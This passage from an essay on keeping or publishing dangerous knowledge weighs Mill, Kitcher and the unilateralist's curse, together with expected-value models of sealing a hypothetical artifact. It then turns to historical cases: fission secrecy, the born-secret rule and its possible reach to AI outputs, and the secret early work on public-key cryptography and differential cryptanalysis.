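Kitcher doubts that Mill's arguments cover scientific research, since Mill was mainly concerned with the opinions by which people direct their lives. Jacobson (2021), in *A Defense of Mill’s Argument for the “Practical Inseparability” of the Liberties*, reads Mill as defending the freedom to express any opinion, without exception. But an algorithm that breaks codes is more like a tool than an opinion, and Mill treated dangerous tools differently. He opposed banning the sale of poisons but accepted that sellers might have to record each buyer's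 name and purpose. Restricted access to the artifact would work in much the same way.

Delay may also lead to deaths. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If a method in the artifact would eventually prevent 1% of those deaths, a five-year delay would result in about half a million more deaths. The decade it takes to develop a new drug doesn't reduce that number, because a programme that starts five years late usually finishes five years late. But this is a stronger argument against sealing the artifact than against restricting it, since vetted medical researchers could use the method while the public waited.

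The harm of withholding knowledge is easy to overlook because nobody can name the patients who would have benefited. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, a paper on how scientists suppress research, accepts that it may be reasonable to consider harms before publication when they are extreme, tangible and demonstrable. It recommends measuring those harms openly instead of relying on the intuitions of small editorial boards.

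Secrecy also gives power to those who keep the secret. In the late 1970s the staff of the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts that the staff believed secrecy let a security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. The keepers of a code-breaking algorithm could read everyone else's messages, which would give them a strong reason to keep calling it too dangerous to release. Publication would end their monopoly, but the power would go at first to whoever could turn the algorithm into working software fastest, probably intelligence agencies, including any that had kept the secret, and some criminals. An independent board that can inspect the secret and order its release looks like a better check on the keepers.

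### Rescher and Kitcher on the limits of inquiry

Rescher takes a middle position in *Forbidden Knowledge* (1987), where he treats knowledge as "only one good among others" and holds that other goods can outweigh it. He also thinks some knowledge could do harm even if nobody misuses it. Lekka-Kowalik, in *Are There Things Which We Should Not Know?*, quotes his remark that there may be knowledge "which people just cannot handle". Her own example is an equation that gives the date of a person's death, barring accident or disease. Once scientists have the equation, people may find it hard to avoid learning their own date, and their neighbours can work it out too.

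Her example also answers a common objection. *Forbidden Knowledge by Roger Shattuck* (2011), a blogger's review of a later book, criticizes Shattuck for never separating forbidden knowledge from forbidden action, and argues that moral questions arise only when people act. With the death equation, learning the answer is enough to cause the harm.

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors has argued that humanity eventually adapts to any knowledge. Lekka-Kowalik replies that adaptation need not be an improvement. Breeders could perhaps adapt farm animals to cramped cages, and the animals would suffer less, but many people would still object. Experience with medical tests is more encouraging. Most people at risk of Huntington's, a fatal disease, choose not to take the genetic test that would tell them whether they will develop it. A right not to know may be enough for knowledge of this kind, but it would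 have to bind insurers and employers as well as doctors.

Kitcher uses Mill's own principles to argue that scientists should not pursue some questions. His main example is research into whether women or members of certain races are naturally less suited to particular roles. Suppose the evidence is so unclear that a fair judge would give the claim a probability of about 50%, but a biased society would treat it as nearly proven. The research is then likely to hurt people who are already worse off and has almost no chance of helping them. Kitcher still opposes a ban, because people would conclude that officials were hiding an uncomfortable truth, and the prejudice would grow. He doesn't expect scientists' own consciences to prevent the research either, since those most attracted to it are the least likely to accept his account of its history.

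Kitcher's reason for avoiding the research, that the evidence is unclear, doesn't apply to most of the artifact, because a checked theorem is clear evidence. His objection to bans still applies, because if a government sealed the plates without explanation, people would imagine that the vault held whatever they most feared or wanted.

*Two Millian Arguments* suggests that free critical dialogue, as the philosopher Helen Longino describes it, could deal with the bias Kitcher fears without restricting anyone. That may be right when the danger is that people will misread evidence, but criticism doesn't stop a code-breaking algorithm from working.

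### How long a secret lasts

Those who hold a piece of knowledge usually decide only when the world gets it, not whether it does. If someone else would have found and published the same result in three years, publishing today adds only the harm and benefit of those three years.

Suppose the chance of rediscovery is 20% each year. The secret then has an 80% chance of lasting one year, a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of lasting two, and about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of lasting five.

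Withholding a discovery can be worthwhile even if someone else will probably rediscover it before publication is safe. Suppose an algorithm breaks a widely used cipher, engineers need five years to replace the cipher, and attackers with the algorithm do 20 units of harm a year until then. Publishing today causes 5 × 20 = 100 units of harm. Suppose instead that the holders tell only the engineers, that others have a 20% chance each year of rediscovering the algorithm, and that attacks begin the year after they do. The expected number of years of attacks is (0.2 × 4) + (0.16 × 3) + (0.128 × 2) + (0.1024 × 1), or about 1.64, and the expected harm is about 33 units. Secrecy prevents about two-thirds of the harm, even though it has only a one-third chance of lasting all five years, because a late rediscovery leaves attackers little time.

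This depends on how quickly the defenders replace the cipher. If publication alarmed everyone into replacing it in two years, it would cause 40 units of harm, hardly more than secrecy would. If secrecy slowed the work to ten years, because few engineers could know why it was urgent, the expected harm would rise to about 111, and the holders would have done better to publish. Secrecy also does badly if an attacker rediscovers the algorithm and tells nobody, since the defenders then don't know they need to hurry.

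In practice nobody knows the rate of rediscovery. Suppose the holders think that 5% and 35% a year are equally likely. The average is still 20%, but the chance that the secret survives five years is now 44%. If it survives, the lower rate becomes much more likely, and the chance of rediscovery in the sixth year is only about 9%. Announcing that the result exists would raise the chance of rediscovery, because rivals would know that the problem has a solution.

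Human precedents suggest fairly high rates of rediscovery. In the 1970s, outsiders took only a few years to rediscover secret British work on encryption. An alien text might be different. Nielsen argues that almost all possible technologies will never exist, however long people explore, because the number of possible designs grows so quickly. If the artifact describes one of those, its finders can't excuse publication by saying someone else would soon have found it.

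### Destroy, seal or publish

Suppose the finders give the artifact a 10% chance of being dangerous. Publishing it has a value of 100 if it is harmless and −1,500 if it is dangerous. Destroying it has a value of 0 either way. They could also seal it in a vault for five years, after which a small team would examine it and publish it only if it is harmless. By then, the value of publishing a harmless artifact would have fallen to 80. Assume for now that the vault stays secure, the team judges correctly and nobody else discovers the contents.

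| Choice | If harmless (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 100 | −1,500 | −60 |
| Seal for five years, then examine | 80 | 0 | 72 |
| Destroy unread | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sealing the artifact is better than destroying it because the finders can destroy a sealed artifact later but can't restore a destroyed one. Economists call the value of keeping this choice open "option value." Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that it can justify postponing an irreversible step even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

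However, vaults can fail. If thieves have a 10% chance of getting the contents, and a theft is as bad as publishing at once, sealing is worth (0.9 × 72) − (0.1 × 60), or about 59. Sealing is worse than destroying the artifact only if the chance of theft exceeds about 55%. But if the harm from a dangerous artifact would be 10,000 instead of 1,500, that threshold falls to about 7%. A holder who fears a catastrophe and doesn't trust the vault should therefore destroy the artifact.

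Waiting is also useless if the team learns nothing. If it knows no more after five years than the finders do today, publishing would still be expected to do more harm than good. The artifact would stay unpublished, and the finders would have risked its theft for no benefit. The scientists in Lem's *His Master's Voice* would be in roughly that position.

The choice between sealing and publishing depends mostly on the size and probability of the harm. With a 10% chance of danger, publishing is better if the harm is below 180. With a harm of 1,500, publishing is better if the chance of danger is below about 1.3%. The possibility of rediscovery makes publishing more attractive. If the chance of rediscovery is 20% a year, the artifact has only a one-in-three chance of still offering anything new after five years, so waiting that long reduces the expected benefit from 100 to 33 rather than to 80.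 With a 10% chance of danger, publishing is then better if the harm is below about 600, provided the finders count benefits and harms only until the date of rediscovery.

A policy that suits one theorem may not suit the whole artifact. Suppose each of 3,000 theorems has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being dangerous. Publishing any one of them is an easy decision, but the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 26%. The finders should therefore open the artifact in small parts and check each part against what they have already released, because theorems can combine.

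### When any one holder can publish

So far the finders have decided as a group. Now suppose that ten people can each publish the artifact on their own, that publishing would be a mistake, and that each independently has a 10% chance of doing it. The probability that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the probability that someone publishes is about 65%. For N holders who each independently have a probability p of making the mistake, the probability that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

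Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Nobody in the example is selfish or careless, but the most optimistic holder decides for everyone, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. One holder's refusal to keep quiet is enough to defeat the others' restraint, as Szilard found in 1939 when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot would not withhold his results on fission.

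In their fuller model, each holder's estimate is the true value of publishing plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a lone holder wrongly publishes 16% of the time, and at least one of four does so about half the time. The risk depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. If all ten holders of the artifact relied on the same faulty briefing, so that they would all make the same mistake or none would, the chance of publication would be 10%, not 65%.

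Any of the ten could also destroy the artifact. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse applies equally when one person can spoil something for everyone. If each person has a 10% chance of wrongly melting the artifact down, the chance that at least one of them does so is again 65%. Copies would protect against this, but each copy makes a leak more likely.

They propose a "principle of conformity," under which people in this situation should make themselves less likely to act alone by enough to cancel the bias. They suggest several ways to do this.

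- The holders can share their evidence and reasoning. This may not produce agreement, and sometimes explaining the danger would itself reveal the secret.
- Each holder can assume that she is the most optimistic of the group and lower her estimate to match. In one version of the model, she should publish only if her estimate exceeds 0.54 when two people could publish, and 1 when four could. In the example with ten holders, each would have to cut her chance of error to about 1% to bring the group's chance back to 10%. Few people can correct their own judgment that precisely.
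- The holders can keep their opinions but let the group decide. Even a rule that the tallest member decides would remove the bias. A majority vote is better. If publication needs six of ten independent votes, the chance of a wrong decision falls from 65% to about 1 in 7,000.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that counting only the votes of those able to act may skew the result, since some people chose not to acquire that ability because they thought doing so was a bad idea. In Robison's story, such a vote would exclude the academics who refuse to peek at the plates, although they probably hold the most cautious views. It would also exclude the people who would bear the consequences.

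The main objection to conformity comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971, although most people with access presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, cites Bostrom and colleagues' concession that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful unilateral acts better than failures. One failure was Thomas Austin's release of a dozen or two rabbits in Australia for hunting in 1859, since their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. They also suggest that scholars of earlier centuries were too deferential, and that the curse may have offset this bias, which is weaker now that science rewards originality.

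The objection still matters because a vote can also block a good decision. Suppose that publishing the artifact would be right, but each of ten holders has only a 40% chance of recognizing this. If they act alone, someone will almost certainly publish. If publishing requires six votes, the chance falls to 17%. Conformity is therefore justified only when wrongly publishing would do much more harm than wrongly staying silent.

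Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that existing institutions already limit the curse for most decisions. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch them. He thinks the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, areas with weak regulation and new technologies. The artifact fits all three descriptions, so its holders should agree on a voting rule before anyone reads it. Someone who proves an ordinary theorem has little reason to poll colleagues before publishing it.

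## Nuclear fission: physicists try to keep a discovery secret

In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei and keep the reaction going. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking about such a chain reaction since 1933. According to the historian Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard had patented the idea in Britain, persuaded the government to keep the patent secret, and suggested in 1935 that nuclear physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind at the time. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

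### Szilard's campaign and the French refusal

Szilard was in New York when news of fission arrived in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a chain reaction he thought would probably never happen, and Szilard by assuming that it would.

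On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), who led a rival group in Paris. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled proposing that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission released neutrons. But he also told Joliot that the letter was only meant to explain a cable he might send later. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot too, and mentioned his own fission experiments but not secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

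The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and his fellow refugee Edward Teller then argued for secrecy. Fermi disagreed but said he would accept a majority decision, and he asked the journal to hold the papers. When the French report appeared, Fermi thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, which was the most important number.

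On 31 March Szilard and the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Authors would keep sending papers to journals, which would record the date of arrival but delay printing. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. A physicist could therefore prove that he had been first without revealing his discovery to Germany. Two prominent British physicists and a group in Washington that was also studying fission promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such a secret from military experts, but he went along with the plan.

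The French called the plan reasonable but too late, because a news service had already told the American press about neutrons seen in Washington. Szilard replied that these neutrons were a harmless side effect of fission. In his last cable, Joliot said he had studied the question and wanted to publish.

Historians explain the refusal differently. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's 1945 account, attributes it to a single letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Weart drew on the memories of Joliot's collaborators and found several more reasons. Joliot believed in open science. His group needed to be first to raise money for nuclear power, and they found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. They also expected copies passing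 between four countries to reach Germany. Most of these doubts were sensible, and any one laboratory could break the agreement for all of them (the unilateralist's curse).

On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the war office. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government.

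Weart thinks Szilard came "within an inch of success". Success would probably have meant a delay of months, since two laboratories had found the neutrons within weeks of each other and counting them was the obvious next step. But that might have kept the number out of print altogether, because physicists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September. Withholding the number would also have delayed the British programme, which began with the same French paper.

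### Voluntary censorship in 1940

American journals kept printing fission research after the war began. Szilard asked the government's new uranium committee to do something about it, and in April 1940 an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to hold his own long paper on reactors, and he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withdraw a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He knew that withholding work could hurt the careers of people without a reputation, and he proposed a special fund to pay young physicists who gave up publication.

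In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Szilard told Turner that his own paper was secret, which suggested that officials were behind the secrecy, and Turner agreed to wait. Then the 15 June issue of the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had made element 93, the first step towards Turner's element. They had not realized that their work had anything to do with fission, and were not defying anybody by publishing it.

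Protests from physicists as far away as Britain helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had proposed a censorship committee at a meeting that Smyth dates to April. Breit wrote to journal editors on his own initiative and asked them to send him any paper related to fission. His committee reviewed the papers by mail, approved the innocuous ones and held back the rest, which only a limited number of researchers could read. Breit promised authors that their work would eventually be printed with its original date. Within a few weeks he controlled American publication on fission, without any law or the involvement of any official. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told him as the French army was collapsing that six months earlier he would have opposed the whole thing.

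Breit's system succeeded where Szilard's had failed partly because it needed the agreement of a few editors in one country rather than every laboratory in four countries. It also kept Szilard's best idea, the guaranteed date. When Berkeley physicists submitted two papers on plutonium in January and March 1941, the *Physical Review* held them until 1946. APS News (2024) quotes the physicist Edward Condon agreeing with the journal's editor that more delay "would do actual harm in interfering with research". Two of the authors, McMillan and Glenn Seaborg, won the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so they evidently didn't lose credit because of the delay.

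### Did hiding the graphite measurement matter?

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The practical candidates were graphite, which is a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that the absorption was very low. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group, eventually asked Fermi to keep it secret, and he did.

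In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made a similar measurement in Heidelberg and got a much higher figure. Germany's physicists gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart wrote in 1976 that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. If so, Pegram's request may be the most valuable act of scientific secrecy on record.

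Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute the story of Bothe's mistake in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They translated the German reports and simulated his experiment with modern software. Neutron absorption is measured in millibarns, and a lower number is better for a reactor. Bothe's figure for pure carbon was 7.5, give or take 1, and a colleague had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8. Fermi's figure was 3.0 and the modern one is about 3.2, but Park and colleagues think Fermi was mostly lucky, because a repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9. Both sides had relied on the same wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons.

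With that value corrected, Bothe's reading for his actual graphite falls only from 9.2 to 7.7, so the graphite was indeed too impure. Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German programme, said after the war that Bothe had overlooked air between the blocks, but in the simulation even 1% of air raises the reading to 17.7. Wilhelm Hanle of Göttingen identified the main impurity, boron, in April 1941. The German army's review of February 1942 mentioned it, but concluded that purer carbon was practically impossible to make. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, in January 1940, and its steelworks badly needed coke of any kind. The Americans succeeded after finding an exceptionally pure coke in Pennsylvania.

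Park and colleagues make the stronger argument about Germany's resources, but the American number would still have been useful to the Germans. Heisenberg had predicted 3 millibarns in 1939, and a published measurement that matched would have given his colleagues reason to suspect their graphite almost a year before Hanle did. They could have used that time to look for clean coke, though they probably could not have got it. Nobody in New York knew that in 1940, so Pegram's request was sensible even if it achieved very little.

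Withholding the measurement may also have held back Fermi's allies, a drawback that accounts of the German programme tend to leave out. French physicists who had escaped to England were committed to heavy water, and the British followed them in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice. Weart believes that the hidden measurement could have led them to take a different approach too.

### What the silence gave away

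In 1940 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium nuclei occasionally split by themselves. During the war he tried without success to persuade colleagues and officials to restart nuclear research. According to The New York Review of Books' review of *Stalin and the Bomb*, David Holloway's history of the Soviet project, he became more determined when he noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin.

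Flerov may not have been the only one to draw conclusions from the silence. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, reproduces a remark by Igor Golovin, a Soviet physicist, that the lack of any American response to the 1940 discovery helped convince the Soviets that America was building a bomb. The blog also offers a more mundane explanation for the silence, that the Soviet Union had signed a pact with Hitler the year before. The censorship was public knowledge. TIME reported during the war that American scientific publications had adopted "voluntary censorship", and that the *Physical Review* had so little left to print that it came out once a month instead of twice.

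It is unclear whether Flerov's letter would have made a difference by itself, according to The New York Review of Books. A more critical review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, credits Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, who ran the atomic espionage and first drew Stalin's attention to the British and American plans in early 1942. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, also trace the Kremlin's interest to intelligence reports, which began arriving soon after the German invasion of June 1941. An archive's summary of a letter to Beria from Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, credits both the scientists and the spies, and describes the programme Stalin started in late 1942 or early 1943 as small.

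The spies could report what the British and Americans planned, which Flerov could not learn from the missing papers. His inference probably made the spies' reports easier to believe, but it seems unlikely to have done more, so withholding the papers backfired only slightly. Breit's committee might have made the gap in the journals less obvious by having well-known physicists keep publishing harmless work, but most of them were too busy building reactors and bombs.

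### Secret from birth

After the war Congress replaced the physicists' voluntary arrangement with a law. Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting information. The Act gave control of atomic energy to a civilian commission and created a category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data concerning" the making or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and the use of that material for power, except what the commission chose to release. A new Act in 1954 added weapon design to this category and let industry use some of the data to develop nuclear power.

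Most government secrets become secret only when an official decides to classify them. Restricted Data is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person works alone and has never seen a classified document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The rule would make a result like McMillan and Abelson's secret before anyone noticed it was dangerous, but somebody would still have to notice the danger in time to prevent publication.

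The government has used the power against private citizens and companies. In 1950 the commission had 3,000 copies of Scientific American burned and the type melted down because of an article by the physicist Hans Bethe. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified the design. According to Secrecy News, officials have also classified at least two privately developed methods of enriching uranium with lasers.

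### The Progressive case

The rule had its one serious court test in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had interviewed scientists and government employees, read what was publicly available and written an article for the *Progressive* about how the hydrogen bomb works. The government admitted that much of the material was public but objected that Morland had put certain concepts together for the first time.

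Judge Robert Warren temporarily stopped publication on 9 March and granted a preliminary injunction later that month. His opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979) compares the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage freedom of the press, while wrongly letting it publish might help to bring about a nuclear war, after which nobody would have any rights to exercise. A judge who reasons this way will nearly always side with the government, because even a small chance of annihilation outweighs almost any other harm.

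The injunction held for about six months. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that the government, by fighting so hard, had more or less confirmed that Morland was right. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, wrote a long letter to a senator with his own account of the subject, and a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed it in September. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported that the Justice Department dropped the case one day later. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The magazine published the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

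It's hard to name anything anyone did in those six months to make the world safer. The lawsuit made an obscure article famous and prompted an amateur to compete with it. It also left the law unsettled, since no higher court has decided whether the born-secret rule violates the constitutional right to free speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, and one influential opinion in that case would have required the government to prove direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

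### Could the rule reach a result conceived by an AI?

The Act defines Restricted Data by its subject and doesn't mention an author, so it doesn't seem to matter whether a person conceived the result. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, think a model that explained how to build a nuclear weapon may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had only combined public sources as Morland did. They think that if anyone can download a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and a user could extract nuclear secrets from them, the weights themselves might be born secret. If the model stays on a company's servers, the company can filter its answers, so perhaps only the outputs would be born secret.

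The Act punishes people who pass on Restricted Data only if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that others will use the data to do so. Zhang and Henderson note that Warren inferred this state of mind almost automatically once he had decided that the information was harmful. They add that AI companies would find it awkward to plead ignorance because they have publicly warned that their models may soon pose nuclear risks.

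A model can produce thousands of results overnight, and if nobody reads them, a company might store Restricted Data for months without knowing it. The data would already be secret by law, but nobody would be guarding it. McMillan and Abelson, by contrast, had colleagues who saw at once what their letter meant.

The rule is also narrow. It is unclear whether it would cover a general theorem that sped up weapons calculations along with weather forecasts and much else, and the Act would not cover an attack on encryption. Congress could pass a similar law for other dangerous results, but courts presume that an order against publication is unconstitutional, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the nuclear version. Even if nuclear secrecy fails, someone who learns how a bomb works still needs material that is very hard to get, whereas someone who learns an algorithm needs only a computer.

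American officials have so far paid more attention to the secrets people enter into AI systems than to those the systems might produce. A notice from the government's Information Security Oversight Office, ISOO (2026), forbids agency staff to enter classified information into unapproved AI systems, but has no procedure for a secret that a system generates on its own. A bill introduced in July comes closer to addressing that problem. *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a programme in which the Department of Energy would test the most advanced models, partly to see whether they generate sensitive nuclear information. The programme would cover only developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. Zhang and Henderson are more worried about smaller developers, which can't rely on private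 conversations with officials to find out whether their model is a secret.

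## Cryptography in the 1970s and 1980s: secret mathematics found again

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand. Governments sent keys by courier, which was practical for embassies but not for millions of bank customers. Public-key encryption removes the need for a courier. The receiver makes two related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can scramble a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can unscramble it.

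Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, had worked out public-key cryptography by 1974 and kept it secret. American academics found the same methods by 1977. This is the closest human precedent to the artifact, because GCHQ was withholding a few pages of mathematics that anyone who rediscovered them could use without uranium or a factory.

### Public keys with small numbers

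You can work through a whole RSA message on a pocket calculator if you use primes even smaller than 61 and 53. Suppose the receiver picks the primes 3 and 11. She publishes their product, 33, and an exponent, 3. To send her the number 4, you cube it to get 64, divide by 33 and send the remainder, 31.

Her private exponent is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2 × 10 = 20. She raises 31 to the seventh power, which gives 27,512,614,111, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, your message. Cubing a number and then taking the seventh power is the same as raising it to the 21st power, and a theorem of Leonhard Euler's implies that dividing the result by 33 always leaves the original number as the remainder. An eavesdropper would need the two primes to work out the 7.

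The same keys can sign a message. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* illustrates this with a message from the Federal Reserve to the Bank of England. To sign the number 4, the owner of the private key raises it to the seventh power, divides by 33 and publishes the remainder, 16. Anyone can cube 16, divide by 33 and get a remainder of 4, which shows that the signer had the private exponent.

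A related method lets two strangers agree on a key in public. They announce a prime, 11, and a base, 2. One secretly picks 3 and announces 2³ = 8. The other secretly picks 4 and announces 5, the remainder when 2⁴ is divided by 11. The first then cubes 5, the second raises 8 to the fourth power, and both get a remainder of 4 after dividing by 11. They can use 4, which neither of them announced, as their key.

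### GCHQ finds it first

James Ellis of GCHQ got the idea from an American wartime telephone scheme in which the receiver adds noise to the line and then subtracts it, so the sender needs no key. In January 1970 Ellis wrote a classified report proving that written messages could be encrypted in the same way. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, calls Ellis's scheme thoroughly impractical, since it relied on large tables. But in November 1973 Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks described what was essentially RSA, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a method very like the exchange with 11 and 2.

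Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea of public-key cryptography and their key exchange in November 1976. Ralph Merkle, who became Hellman's student, had been working on the same problem independently. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised RSA in 1977. After *Scientific American* described it that August, 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report, according to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014).

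GCHQ stayed silent for another twenty years. In December 1997 it put the first of six papers on the internet, less than a month after Ellis died. The evidence for its priority therefore comes from the agency itself, and the security researcher Ross Anderson questioned it at the time. But Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted the claim, and Schneier writes that experts believe it. In 2016 GCHQ's director released two of Ellis's 1970 papers to accompany a speech at MIT, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography*.

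After August 1977 the mathematics was public, so GCHQ's silence hid only the fact that it had known it. Even before then, it is hard to see how secrecy helped Britain. Public-key encryption protects messages and doesn't break anyone's cipher, so GCHQ could only hope that its targets would keep using weaker systems. MIT patented RSA, and the Americans got the credit.

### A method of attack that IBM kept quiet

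IBM and America's NSA kept a more dangerous secret, a way to break ciphers. In the early 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The US government adopted it in 1977, and banks used it widely. DES scrambles 64 bits of data at a time in 16 rounds, using a 56-bit key and a set of lookup tables called S-boxes.

Differential cryptanalysis attacks such a cipher by comparing pairs of messages. Mixing the same key into both messages doesn't change the difference between them, just as adding £10 to two bank balances doesn't change the gap between them. So an attacker who chose the messages knows the difference between the two inputs to a table without knowing the key. If the table turns that difference into some output differences more often than others, the output differences that appear show which inputs, and therefore which keys, are more likely. With enough pairs, the attacker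 can identify the right key.

Biham and Shamir (1990) gave the first public account of the attack in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. They could break a version of DES with eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer, and any version with up to 15 rounds faster than by trying all 2⁵⁶ keys. But the full cipher resisted the attack much better than it would have with randomly chosen tables.

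Shortly before Biham and Shamir's book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, went to the publisher, Don Coppersmith, who had been on IBM's design team, revealed that the team had known about differential cryptanalysis in 1974 and had chosen the tables with it in mind. The NSA had asked IBM to keep the method secret because it was powerful against many other ciphers. In his 1994 paper, *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith wrote that breaking full DES this way would take more than 10¹⁵ bytes of chosen text, or a million gigabytes.

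This secret gave its holders an advantage, because DES was protected against the attack while designers elsewhere built ciphers without knowing about it. Biham and Shamir developed the first version of their method against one of these, a Japanese cipher called FEAL, whose users would have been better off if IBM had published.

Secrecy also made DES look worse than it was. IBM and the NSA could not explain how the tables had been chosen without revealing the attack, so critics suspected a hidden trapdoor. Critics were right to suspect the key, because the NSA had pressed IBM to shorten it from 64 bits to 48. The two settled on 56, which left 1/256 as many keys to try as 64 bits would have. Inman, the NSA's director, said in 1979 that the charge of tampering to weaken the standard was "totally false". Stanford Magazine calls his statements misleading, if not incorrect.

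### How long the secrets lasted

| Discovery | Found in secret | Found openly | Time until rediscovery | Holders' disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | November 1976 | Almost 7 years | December 1997 |
| RSA | November 1973 | August 1977 | Almost 4 years | December 1997 |
| Key exchange | 1974 | November 1976 | 2 to 3 years | December 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | July 1990 | About 16 years | By 1994 |

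The open discoveries are dated by publication, so the actual times to rediscovery were slightly shorter. There were four rediscoveries in about 29 combined years of secrecy, or roughly a one-in-seven chance each year. At that rate, a secret would have slightly less than even odds of lasting five years.

That rate is probably too high, because the table includes only secrets that outsiders rediscovered. If GCHQ and the NSA still hold three comparable discoveries from the early 1970s that nobody else has made, those would add about 150 years of successful secrecy, and the rate would fall to about 2% a year. Nobody outside the agencies knows how many such discoveries exist, if any. The first three rows are also closely related, since Cocks and Williamson both built on Ellis's idea, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman built on Diffie and Hellman's.

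In the early 1970s, unlike today, very few people outside governments worked on encryption, which must have helped these secrets last.

### The Meyer letter and the secrecy orders

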